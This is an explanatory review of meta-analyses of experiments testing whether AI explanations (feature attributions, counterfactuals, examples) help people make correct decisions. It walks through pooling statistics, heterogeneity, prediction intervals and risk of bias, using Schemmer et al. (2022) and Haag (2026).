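# Meta-analytic evidence from human-subject studies of explainable AI

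## How experiments test an AI explanation and how their results are pooled

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that present reasons for a model's output in a form people can understand. Many machine-learning models compute a prediction from so many fitted numbers that nobody can find the reasons for it by inspecting the model. An XAI method might instead list the inputs that most influenced the prediction or show a similar past case. Designers of decision aids add explanations in the hope that seeing the reasons will help a doctor, judge or loan officer follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

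Many experiments have tested whether people actually do this, and their results conflict. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes that some found better decisions with explanations, while others found no difference or worse decisions. The usual way to deal with such a conflict is meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies. How much it can settle depends on what happened in those studies.

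### One experiment from start to finish

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that is typical in most respects. The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $4 each. Half of the participants read short descriptions of criminal defendants and judged whether each would reoffend within two years. The other half read census records and judged whether each person's income was above or below a threshold. Everyone did ten practice cases and then fifty that counted. For each case, they chose one of two answers, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then learned whether the answer was correct (outcome feedback). Each answer was correct half the time, so guessing would average 50% accuracy. The median participant finished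 in 18 minutes.

The groups differed in the help they got. The unaided group saw only the description. The AI-only group also saw a model's prediction, and the explained-AI group saw the prediction and a reason for it. Each group had fifty people for each type of case. The models were right about 82% of the time on income and 68% on reoffending.

On the income cases, both groups with AI were more accurate than the unaided group. The explained-AI and AI-only groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending cases no two groups differed significantly. Unaided participants already scored 63.7% there, and a model with 68% accuracy had little to add. Few people did better than the model they were working with: 14 of the 200 who saw predictions. (Whether a person with AI can beat the better of the two working alone is the question of synergy.)

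In another design, used in Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), participants commit to an answer, see the model's prediction, and can then revise their answer. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Some researchers replace the decision with a proxy task, such as predicting what the AI will say. But *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results on proxy tasks did not predict results on real decisions.

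### Three explanations of one case

An invented census record describes a 45-year-old married man with a university degree who works 45 hours a week in a clerical job. The model estimates a 0.80 probability that he earns more than the income threshold. Because this is above the 0.50 cutoff, the model predicts a high income.

A *feature-attribution* explanation splits that number among the inputs. Starting from an average of 0.50, it might show +0.18 for being married, +0.14 for the degree, +0.04 for the working hours and −0.06 for the clerical job. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature-attribution methods. A related type of explanation, feature importance, ranks the inputs by how much they affect the model's predictions in general and need not refer to this man.

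An *example-based* explanation shows similar people from the data. The participant might see a married 43-year-old clerk with a degree who had a high income, and another, aged 47, who had a low income, perhaps with the model's prediction for each.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the prediction, for example, "had he been single and without a degree, the prediction would have been a low income." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The smallest change is not always the most useful one, since nobody can change some inputs.

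These formats give different information, even about the same prediction. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose change reverses the decision, with no smaller subset that would do the same. An input can have a large weight and still not reverse the decision by itself. In the invented case, marriage has the largest weight, but if the contributions simply add up, removing it leaves 0.62, which is still a "yes". Removing only the degree leaves 0.66. Removing both lowers the figure to 0.48 and reverses the decision. A participant who looks at the attribution list might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that marriage decided the outcome.

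People also reason differently with each format. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples disrupted participants' own intuitions about the answer less than feature-based explanations did. Examples also gave a strong sign that the model was unreliable when it had got both of the displayed examples wrong, and feature weights have no comparable way of showing this. But a ranking of formats may not hold across tasks. Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation on predicting reoffending (782 participants) and forest cover (561 participants), and the effects differed greatly between the two tasks. Most people in their pilot study felt they knew more about reoffending.

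The boundaries between types are partly a matter of convention. Alufaisan and colleagues used "anchors", which are short if-then rules stating which inputs are enough to fix a prediction, whatever the other inputs are. Haag classifies anchors as counterfactuals, reasoning that they express the same idea in logically opposite form.

### What to compare with what

Suppose that unaided participants get 60% of cases right, participants with a prediction get 70%, and participants with a prediction and an explanation get 71%. A researcher who ran only the first and last groups would find a gain of 11 points from "explainable AI". Ten of those points come from the prediction. In general:

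(explained-AI − unaided) = (AI-only − unaided) + (explained-AI − AI-only)

The last term is the added effect of explanation, and estimating it requires an AI-only group. In the income cases above, for example, participants did clearly better with explained AI than with no help (p < 0.001). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without their AI-only condition, they could have drawn the "reasonable but flawed" inference that explanations improve decisions.

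Even this comparison includes the effects of anything else that comes with the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the explanation appeared word by word and the answer buttons appeared only after it had finished, so the groups with explanations also had longer to look at each case.

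Researchers must also choose what to measure. Accuracy is the share of cases that a participant decides correctly. Reliance is whether a participant follows the system's advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

These can move separately. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, either bare or with a written explanation in one of three degrees of persuasiveness. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance did: people followed the AI more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation than when it came with none. A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. In a task with two possible answers,

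accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its correct predictions that the participant follows, and *o* the share of its wrong predictions that the participant follows. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses *o* as its measure of over-reliance. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a rise of 3 points in *r* and 7 points in *o* cancel exactly. Participants lean on the AI more and are no more accurate than before. In the experiment with GPT-4o, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. More reliance is therefore not in itself good news, and reviewers who want to know whether it was appropriate have to look at *r* and *o* separately.

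Questionnaires also cannot replace measurements of accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants' subjective ratings on real decision tasks did not predict their performance on those tasks.

### From many experiments to one average

A systematic review searches the literature by a stated procedure, selects studies by stated criteria, and describes what they did and found. A meta-analysis averages the numerical results of such studies. The two often appear in one article, but a systematic review need not include a meta-analysis. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical research, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that an average can mislead when the studies vary greatly, especially when some point towards benefit and others towards harm.

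Averaging requires a common scale. One experiment may report the percentage of correct answers and another a score out of twenty, so meta-analysts divide each difference between groups by the spread of individual scores. The usual version is Hedges' g, also called the standardised mean difference:

g = J × (mean of explained-AI group − mean of AI-only group) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in total. With 100 participants it is 0.992, so it rarely matters much. On the reoffending cases, the standard deviation of accuracy among unaided participants was 9.24 percentage points, so a g of 0.10 would mean a difference of a little under one point, or about half a case in fifty.

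Deeks and colleagues caution that standardising assumes standard deviations differ between studies only because the measurement scales differ. In these experiments, standard deviations also depend on how many cases each participant judges. If someone has a 65% chance of getting each case right, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points over 20 cases and 7 over 50. The same gain in percentage points can therefore produce a larger g in an experiment with more cases.

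Now take three invented studies of the added effect of explanation:

| Study | g | Standard error | Weight, fixed effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 23.5% | 31.2% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| C | −0.20 | 0.15 | 23.5% | 31.2% |

The standard error expresses how far an estimate is likely to stray from the truth by chance. An error of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 90 people per group, and 0.10 to roughly 200. Inverse-variance weighting gives each study the weight w = 1/SE², here 44.4, 100 and 44.4, so that precise studies count for more. The pooled mean is

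M = Σ(w × g) / Σw = (17.8 + 10 − 8.9) / 188.9 = 0.10

and its standard error is 1/√Σw = 0.073. The 95% confidence interval, M ± 1.96 × SE, runs from −0.04 to 0.24. It expresses the uncertainty about the mean: an interval calculated in this way will contain the true mean in 95% of repetitions, if the assumptions hold.

The assumption so far is that of a fixed-effect model, in which all three studies estimate one and the same true effect and differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of one wall. It is a strange thing to believe about experiments with different tasks, models and explanations, and the data let one check it. The statistic Q adds up the weighted squared distances from the mean:

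Q = Σ w × (g − M)² = 44.4 × 0.09 + 0 + 44.4 × 0.09 = 8

If only chance were at work, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one, which is 2. The excess is evidence of heterogeneity, meaning variation beyond sampling error. Two common statistics express it:

I² = (Q − 2) / Q = 6/8 = 75%

τ² = (Q − 2) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 6/115 ≈ 0.05

I² is the share of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity, and τ² is the variance of the true effects themselves. (The formula for τ² is the oldest and simplest one. Newer estimators perform better but are hard to do by hand.)

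I² is more popular than Q and easier to misread. If all three standard errors doubled, as if each study had a quarter of the participants, and the estimates stayed the same, Q would fall to 2 and I² to zero, although A and C would still differ by 0.60. A low I² may mean only that the studies were too small to show their differences. Deeks and colleagues offer rough bands, with 75% and above as "considerable", but Brini and Leung would prefer that nobody used such labels. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend τ, the square root of τ², because it is on the same scale as g. Here τ is 0.23, so if the true effects are normally distributed around 0.10, about two thirds of them lie between −0.13 and 0.33, and about a third lie below zero.

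A random-effects model accounts for this variation by assuming that the true effect differs from study to study and estimating the average of those effects. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²), which makes the weights more even, as the last column of the table shows. The mean stays at 0.10 because the example is symmetrical, but its standard error doubles to 0.153 and the confidence interval widens from (−0.04, 0.24) to (−0.20, 0.40). The more even weights also give small studies more influence on the mean, which is a problem if those studies report inflated effects, as they may under publication bias.

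Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because it treats τ² as known when three studies are too few to estimate it reliably. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which Haag uses and Brini and Leung recommend as the default, allows for that uncertainty and here gives an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. Neither interval is reliable with so little data. Deeks and colleagues consider the adjusted one likely to be too wide with only two or three studies, and advise reporting both.

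### What to expect from the next study

A confidence interval around a random-effects mean describes the average, and a designer who is about to add explanations to one particular system needs to know how far that system might depart from it. For this there is the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where t comes from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are studies. With three studies t is 4.30, and the interval runs from −1.08 to 1.28, which is useless. Deeks and colleagues suggest having at least five studies before calculating one, and Brini and Leung generally ten. An older version of the formula, which Chatfield and colleagues still give, takes off two degrees of freedom instead of one. With few studies the difference is enormous: t would be 12.7 here.

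The interval becomes informative when there are more studies. With thirty studies instead of three, and the same mix of precision, mean and τ², the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.01 and 0.19, so a paper could report a statistically significant benefit of explanations. The prediction interval would run from −0.38 to 0.58. Both intervals would be correct, because the average effect is positive but the next experiment could quite easily find that explanations do harm. More studies would not remove the uncertainty about the next experiment's result, because it comes from real differences between settings.

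Researchers try to account for those differences with moderator analysis, which asks whether some feature of the studies goes along with larger or smaller effects. A subgroup analysis pools, say, the studies with counterfactual explanations and those with example-based ones separately, and then tests the difference between the two means. It is a mistake to skip that test and note merely that one mean is significant and the other is not, since the second group may simply contain fewer data. Meta-regression does the same job for features that come in degrees, such as the accuracy of the AI. It fits a line through the study effects:

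effect = b₀ + b₁ × feature + remaining between-study variation + sampling error

Deeks and colleagues advise against it with fewer than ten studies. In the invented example, studies A and C will differ in their task, pay, participants, model and many other ways, and any of these differences could explain the gap between 0.40 and −0.20. Having more studies helps, but the comparison is still not an experiment, because nobody randomly assigns studies to use images or tables, even if people within each study are randomly assigned to see an explanation or not. If image studies show larger effects, the cause may be the images or something else that researchers who work with images tend to do.

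## The first meta-analysis of decision accuracy, 2022

The first paper to pool experiments on whether explanations help people decide correctly was *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). On average, people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation were clearly more accurate than people with no AI help, but not detectably more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. The second result is easy to overinterpret, partly because it is based on much less data than the first.

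### From 393 records to nine articles

The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work that combined explainable AI with a user study. By February 2022 they had 393 records. They kept articles that measured how well people did a task both alone and with AI, then checked the work those articles cited and the work that cited them. This gave them 33 articles.

They then kept only studies that used classification tasks, reported mean accuracy and assigned different participants to each condition. People who go through several conditions improve with practice, which would distort the comparison. They also needed sample sizes and a measure of how much individual scores varied, and wrote to authors who had not reported them. Nine articles remained. Many researchers had not published the spread of scores in their AI-only group, and Schemmer and colleagues call the resulting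 small sample the main limitation of their comparison with AI alone.

Schemmer and colleagues report 44 "studies", each of which is a treatment arm, meaning one group of participants who got one kind of help. Bansal and colleagues (2021) supplied 14 of the 44 by testing four or five kinds of help on each of three tasks: judging book reviews, judging beer reviews and answering law-school admission questions. All the arms within a task share one unaided group. To avoid counting the same people repeatedly, Schemmer and colleagues divided that group up, so that 100 unaided readers of book reviews became five groups of 20. But the five comparisons still use the same unaided average, so if those 100 people happened to do badly, all five effects would be too high. The meta-analytic model treats the effects as independent, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

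### The two averages

| | Explained AI against unaided | Explained AI against AI-only |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 33 | 11 |
| Articles they come from | 7 | 6 |
| Participants counted | 5,083 | 999 |
| Hedges' g | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.39 to 0.79 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| I² | 85% | 57% |
| Prediction interval | −0.54 to 1.71 | −0.59 to 0.74 |

The first average includes any effect of the AI's prediction alone. Schemmer and colleagues say so in the body of the article, where they interpret the average as the benefit of some form of AI advice. In the abstract, however, they call it a positive impact of XAI, and hurried readers will remember it that way.

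It is tempting to subtract 0.07 from 0.59 and credit the remaining 0.52 to the prediction. But the two averages come from different sets of experiments: 26 of the 33 comparisons with unaided people come from three articles that had no AI-only group by the reviewers' definition. Only four articles had all three groups. These are their mean accuracies, as given in the meta-analysis:

| Task | Unaided | AI-only | Explained AI |
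|---|---|---|---|
| Is this meal high in fat? (photos) | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Which breed is this dog? (photos) | 68.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Is this person's income high? (table) | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Will this defendant reoffend? (table) | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| Is this comment toxic? (text) | 54.4% | 52.5% | 51.8% to 52.6% |

In the three tasks where AI helped, most of the gain came from the prediction. The added effect of explanations ranged from an increase of 6 points to a decrease of about 4. The meal photos come from the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. According to Schemmer and colleagues, this was the only one of the nine articles to find a significant benefit of explanations over predictions alone.

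Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Participants in the last column of the dog-breed row saw only how certain the model was, with no reasons. Two of the 11 comparisons with AI alone test only confidence scores, and the dog-breed one has the largest weight of all (15.7%). If both are left out and the average is recalculated from the published figures, it changes only slightly, to about 0.11, and stays non-significant.

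The same decision had a larger effect on which data entered the comparison. Bansal and colleagues gave their basic AI group a prediction with a confidence score. Under the 2022 definition, that group had already received an explanation, so the largest contributor to the meta-analysis had no AI-only group and was left out of the most important comparison. Eleven of the study's arms did include a real explanation, and their mean accuracies were all within 1.5 percentage points of the confidence-only group on the same task, six above and five below. If Schemmer and colleagues had counted predictions with confidence scores as AI-only, as Haag later did, their estimate would probably still have been small, but it would have been based on far more people.

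### What −0.59 to 0.74 means for a designer

The standard deviations in these experiments mostly lie between 5 and 15 percentage points. Taking 10 as a round figure, a designer deciding whether to show explanations alongside a model's predictions faces a prediction interval that runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7. A user who decides fifty cases would then make between three fewer and nearly four more correct decisions. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, as the meta-analytic model assumes, roughly two in five of them are below zero.

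So the average of 0.07 is almost useless for predicting the result for one system. The designer would have to test the explanations on the actual task, with an AI-only group for comparison.

Even this wide interval applies only to systems like those in the sample. Schemmer and colleagues describe all the experiments as online studies with participants from platforms such as Mechanical Turk, but van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) recruited through a Dutch research institute and a university and reimbursed travel costs. Those participants were also lay people, and they made decisions about an illness they did not have.

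### Reoffending and income: one experiment, opposite results

The most negative estimate in both comparisons comes from the reoffending half of the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues. The group with explanations scored about four points below each of the other two, for a g of −0.55 against AI-only and −0.45 against unaided. In the income half, the corresponding effects are 0.28 and 0.78. The effect changed sign even though both halves had the same researchers, recruitment, pay and type of explanation.

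Each participant got a random draw of fifty cases, so the AI's accuracy varied from person to person, averaging 84% on income and 69% on reoffending. Among participants who saw predictions, the AI's accuracy explained 28% of the variation in their own scores. Explanations had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for this accuracy. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Explanations did not improve this ability or raise their confidence.

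Some participants seem to have made little use of the AI. Of the 200 who saw predictions, 80 said they had worked from the data and did not mention the AI, while 16 said they had relied mainly on it. In the explained-AI groups, 25 people said they had combined the data with the AI's prediction, compared with 14 in the groups that saw the prediction alone. On reoffending, ten people in the AI-only group were more accurate than the predictions they saw, compared with three in the explained-AI group. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that additional information can hinder decisions even when it is relevant. However, participants who saw explanations did not take significantly longer to answer.

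The estimate of −0.55 may also overstate the harm explanations did here. In the original analysis, every p-value for a difference between groups on the reoffending cases was above 0.75, whereas in the meta-analysis the interval for explained AI against AI-only runs from −0.95 to −0.15. Alufaisan and colleagues corrected for testing many pairs of groups, which explains part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it. Schemmer and colleagues had to read many values off charts, which two researchers did separately before discussing their differences. They arrived at a standard deviation of 7.0 points for the two groups with AI, while Alufaisan and colleagues state in their text a standard deviation of 9.2 for the unaided group. A smaller standard deviation produces a larger standardized effect from the same difference in accuracy.

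The most positive estimate has the same weakness. In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, 45 people in three groups chose insulin doses for imagined situations, with advice that was right two thirds of the time. One group saw only the advice, one also saw a rule behind it, and one also saw an example. In the meta-analysis, the examples have an effect of 1.36, which is very large for this field. Yet the original test found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups (p = 0.19), and the means and standard deviations in the meta-analysis would have made that test clearly significant. The explanations did make people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right.

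With only 11 comparisons, a single estimate can noticeably change the average. Recalculating without the insulin estimate lowers it from 0.07 to about 0.01, while leaving out only the reoffending estimate raises it to about 0.14.

### Text against tables

Schemmer and colleagues also compared types of data. With text, people assisted by explainable AI did much better than unaided people (g = 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.93, 23 comparisons). With tables, they did no better (g = 0.01, −0.24 to 0.26, 8 comparisons). The difference is significant (p < 0.0001), and the team suggest that people may find text more intuitive. They left out images because only two articles used them.

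This result says nothing about the added effect of explanation, because the comparison is with unaided people. Predictions alone might help more with text.

It is also doubtful that data type is the cause. The team warn that the table subgroup comes from only two articles, and seven of its eight comparisons involve predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend or break the terms of their pretrial release. The eighth, the income task, has an effect of 0.78, which is higher than the average for text. The results could just as well mean that AI does not help lay people predict what defendants will do. That would not be surprising, since nobody predicts this very well. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the model was less than five points more accurate than unaided participants on reoffending but 18 points more accurate on income, so participants had much more to gain from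 following its advice on income.

Effects also vary across the text tasks. They range from −0.33 to −0.23 for toxic comments and from 1.23 to 1.65 for spotting fake hotel reviews.

The best evidence for the data-type explanation comes from Liu and colleagues (2021), who used both kinds of data in one project. Their participants gained when they guessed people's professions from short biographies (0.62 to 0.69) but gained little or nothing on two tables about defendants (−0.22 to 0.08). This rules out differences between research teams as the cause. But the subject changed along with the format, and Liu and colleagues wondered whether the tables were harder. Isolating the effect of format would require showing the same cases to one group as prose and to another as a table.

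The tiny p-value was calculated as if the 31 comparisons were independent, but they come from five articles. Even a correct p-value could not show which difference between the tasks was responsible.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Schemmer and colleagues write in their abstract that they "find no effect of explanations" compared with predictions alone. In the text they write, more accurately, that they did not find a significant difference. The confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30 includes zero, but it also includes an average effect of 0.30, which at a standard deviation of 10 points would mean 3 more correct decisions in every hundred. That improvement could well matter in a hospital or a bank. To show that explanations make no meaningful difference, a meta-analyst would have to state how large an effect would matter and then find an interval that lies entirely between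 a loss and a gain of that size, which was not possible with only six articles.

The data contain some evidence that explanations do affect accuracy. If they never did, the 11 estimates would differ only by chance, and the test for heterogeneity rejects this (p < 0.01). Taken at face value, this result means that explanations helped or harmed in at least some of these experiments, and that the average is near zero partly because the benefits and harms cancel out. The evidence is tentative, because standard deviations that are too small also inflate the heterogeneity statistic, and the two most extreme estimates are the ones in doubt.

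Haag repeated the meta-analysis in 2026 with more articles and got an estimate of 0.09, close to the earlier 0.07 but this time statistically significant. Haag attributes the first, non-significant result to the small number of articles.

Researchers still cite the 2022 result in its stronger form. Marusich and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the experiment with defendants and incomes, cite it for the claim that explanations based on rules or features typically do not improve decisions. They cite that experiment as further support, although it is one of the nine articles in the meta-analysis and already counted towards the average.

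## A larger meta-analysis of decision accuracy, 2026

Haag pooled 27 articles, three times as many as the 2022 team, with 33 studies and 131 groups of participants. The added effect of explanation averaged 0.09, which was statistically significant but probably amounts to only about one more correct decision in a hundred. Even this small effect is uncertain, because it depends partly on four studies with a high risk of bias and on treating results from the same experiment as independent.

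### From 235 relevant articles to 27

Haag searched three databases and then followed citations in both directions from the relevant articles. This produced 235 articles that tested feature-attribution, counterfactual or example-based explanations on people and measured how well those people did a task. Of these, 208 failed a further criterion:

| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| No unaided or AI-only group | 82 |
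| Unsuitable design, with the same people in several conditions | 47 |
| No objective result in the form of right or wrong decisions | 37 |
| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
| Participants predicted what the model would say | 15 |
| No standard deviation available | 8 |

Most of these exclusions are defensible, but they narrow what the averages cover. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see either feature weights or examples, with no other group, cannot show whether explanations help. But such experiments provide the most direct evidence on which format helps more, and the later comparison of formats leaves them out.

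The second exclusion is the most debatable. When the same people are tested with and without explanations, what they learn from the explanations may still help them after the explanations are gone. According to the Cochrane handbook, this carry-over usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. But the handbook recommends excluding such experiments only when the design does not suit the subject, partly because they need fewer participants for the same precision. A researcher who can recruit only a dozen radiologists has good reason to test each of them twice, so this criterion may well remove more experts than crowdworkers.

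The meta-analysis covers only decisions that are right or wrong, which excludes numerical estimates such as demand forecasts. If an explanation brought an estimate much closer to the truth, the meta-analysis would not capture the improvement. One of Haag's own earlier experiments used such estimates. The averages also leave out explanations that people see only after deciding, to learn from. However, excluding tasks in which people predict the model's output makes the pool more relevant, since results on these proxy tasks are a poor guide to real decisions.

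Haag excluded only eight articles for lack of a standard deviation. For some other articles, Haag used figures from the 2022 meta-analysis. Both meta-analyses include the experiments on reoffending and insulin doses. The 2022 figures for those experiments fit poorly with the original significance tests, so both averages may include the same doubtful numbers.

The 27 articles date from 2020 to 2024. Their participants judged hotel reviews, loan applicants, offensive tweets, photographs of wild bees and whether strawberries were rotten, among other things. The three kinds of explanation do not include the prose that language models now write to justify their answers, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that including it would not have changed the results much. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 24 of the 80 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share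 was similar with neutral written explanations and lower with persuasive ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction first and then an explanation, which in some cases a language model had written. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34% where the AI was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% where it was right.

### An average gain of about one percentage point

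| | Explained AI against unaided | Explained AI against AI-only |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 38 | 68 |
| Articles they come from | 10 | 23 |
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Hedges' g | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| I² | 86% | 50% |

The comparison with AI-only groups now has more than seven times as many participants as in 2022. This is partly because Haag counted predictions with a confidence score as AI-only support, and so could include the large experiments on book and beer reviews. This choice also means that the AI-only groups did not all get the same help, which Haag lists as a limitation.

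Converting 0.09 into percentage points requires knowing how much accuracy varies from person to person. In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a standard deviation of 12 points before participants saw the AI's advice and about 9 points after. The average gain is 1.1 points if the standard deviation is 12, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9, and 0.8 points if it is 9. The standard deviation of 9 is arguably the better guide, because both groups in this comparison have the AI's help. By the same conversion, the 0.52 for explained AI against no help is about 5 to 6 points, though the two averages come from mostly different experiments.

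Haag (2024) presented a first version of this meta-analysis at a workshop, in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*. It covered 14 articles and 16 studies. The average effect was also 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18, and Haag concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. The 2026 conclusion was that they improve performance slightly. The conclusion changed because the lower end of the interval moved from just below zero to just above it, while the estimate stayed the same.

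The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between settings. If all 68 comparisons were equally precise, τ would be about 0.22 and the prediction interval would run from roughly −0.35 to 0.53. With a standard deviation of 12 points, that interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. Explanations would reduce accuracy in about a third of settings.

### Removing the outliers

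Haag recalculated each average while leaving out one result at a time. The average for explained AI against AI-only stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, and the average against unaided people stayed between 0.47 and 0.55, so no single result accounts for either average.

A second check removed every estimate unusually far from the average. In the comparison with unaided people, removing three estimates reduced the effect from 0.52 to 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60) but lowered I² only from 86% to 84%. In the comparison with AI-only, removing five estimates left the average at 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) but cut I² from 50% to 15%. Haag infers that a few unusual study conditions, rather than widespread inconsistency, cause most of the variation in the added effect of explanation.

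That inference is weaker than it looks, because removing the most extreme results from any set makes the rest look more alike. In 68 equally precise results from a single normal distribution, the five most extreme would account for about 36% of Q, the statistic used to calculate I². Removing them would have cut I² from 50% to about 27%, even though none of them was unusual. The five outliers here account for 45% of Q, so they are only somewhat more extreme than that.

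The Cochrane handbook advises against excluding studies because of their results, since reviewers can nearly always find some feature that sets a study apart. It recommends showing the analysis with and without such studies, as Haag does. The analysis without them is good evidence that the small average effect does not depend on extreme results, but poor evidence that explanations will have a similar effect in most systems, because a designer cannot know in advance whether a new system will be an exception.

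### Sixty-eight comparisons from 29 studies

Many of the studies tested several explanations against one AI-only group. Like the 2022 team, Haag divided the shared group among the comparisons. *Multiple comparisons*, a section of a meta-analysis guide that Haag cites, recommends this only as a partial remedy.

The groups in a study also share a task, a model and a source of participants, so their effects can be related even after the control group is divided up. If explanations are useful for the task, all the effects from that study will tend to be high. Separate articles can be related in this way too. Three of the 23 articles come from the same group of researchers, who asked people whether mushrooms were edible, and all three found that explanations helped. Their samples and settings differed, but they are not fully independent tests of explainable AI.

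*Dealing with effect size multiplicity in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* describes two broad strategies: reducing each study to a single effect, or including several effects per study. With the second, the model should allow for effects from the same study resembling one another. Otherwise the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. How much too narrow depends on the correlation ρ between effects within a study. With m comparisons in every study, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

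1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The 68 comparisons come from 29 studies, so the average number per study (m) is about 2.3. The published t-value is 2.39 and significance requires about 2.00, so the result would lose its significance if the variance were 43% larger, which happens when the correlation within studies (ρ) is about 0.3. Dividing the control groups already corrects for some of the dependence, so the remaining correlation may be lower. But 0.3 would not be surprising for groups doing the same task with the same model, so the statistically significant estimate of 0.09 is less secure than its p-value of 0.02 suggests.

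### Risk of bias

Haag also asked whether weaker studies reported larger effects, using a standard tool from medical research. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic departure from what a large, flawless randomised trial would find. Their tool covers five places where it can arise:

- the random assignment of participants to groups
- departures from the intended treatment
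- missing results
- the measurement of the outcome
- the choice of which result to report

For each of these, reviewers answer fairly factual questions, such as whether the order of assignment was random. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers may override. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five.

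Outcome measurement was not a problem in these experiments, since each answer was either right or wrong. The most common weakness was in how researchers assigned participants to groups. Many articles did not describe the method or check whether the groups were similar at the start. Some researchers also excluded people after assigning them. If long explanations make careless participants give up or fail an attention check, the explained-AI group would end up with a larger share of careful people than the AI-only group, and would do better even if nobody learned anything from the explanations.

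Haag rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. These ratings are somewhat lenient, because a study still counted as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan. Haag allowed this because few researchers in these fields register their plans in advance. Without a published plan, though, nobody can tell whether researchers chose their analysis after seeing the data.

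| Explained AI against AI-only | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 |
| High risk | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | below 0.01 |

The effect rises with the risk of bias, and the test for a difference between the three groups is significant (p = 0.02). However, the p-value printed for the middle group, also 0.02, must be wrong if it comes from the same test as the group's interval, which includes zero. The interval is centred on the estimate, as it should be, and would correspond to a p-value of around 0.15, so the text's description of this effect as statistically significant is probably a mistake. Some other p-values are slightly off, but not by enough to change a conclusion.

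The evidence that effects rise steadily with risk of bias is weak. The low-risk and middle groups differ by only 0.06, which could easily be chance, and nearly all of the significant difference comes from the high-risk group. The workshop version had the same jump for high-risk studies but no steady rise, with effects of 0.07 for low risk, −0.02 for some concerns and 0.38 for high risk. The comparison with unaided people included no high-risk studies, and its low-risk studies reported a larger effect than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference was not significant.

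The high-risk group consists of four studies with nine comparisons. These studies may have found larger effects because of their flaws, or because they had easier tasks or better explanations. Four studies are too few to separate these possibilities reliably.

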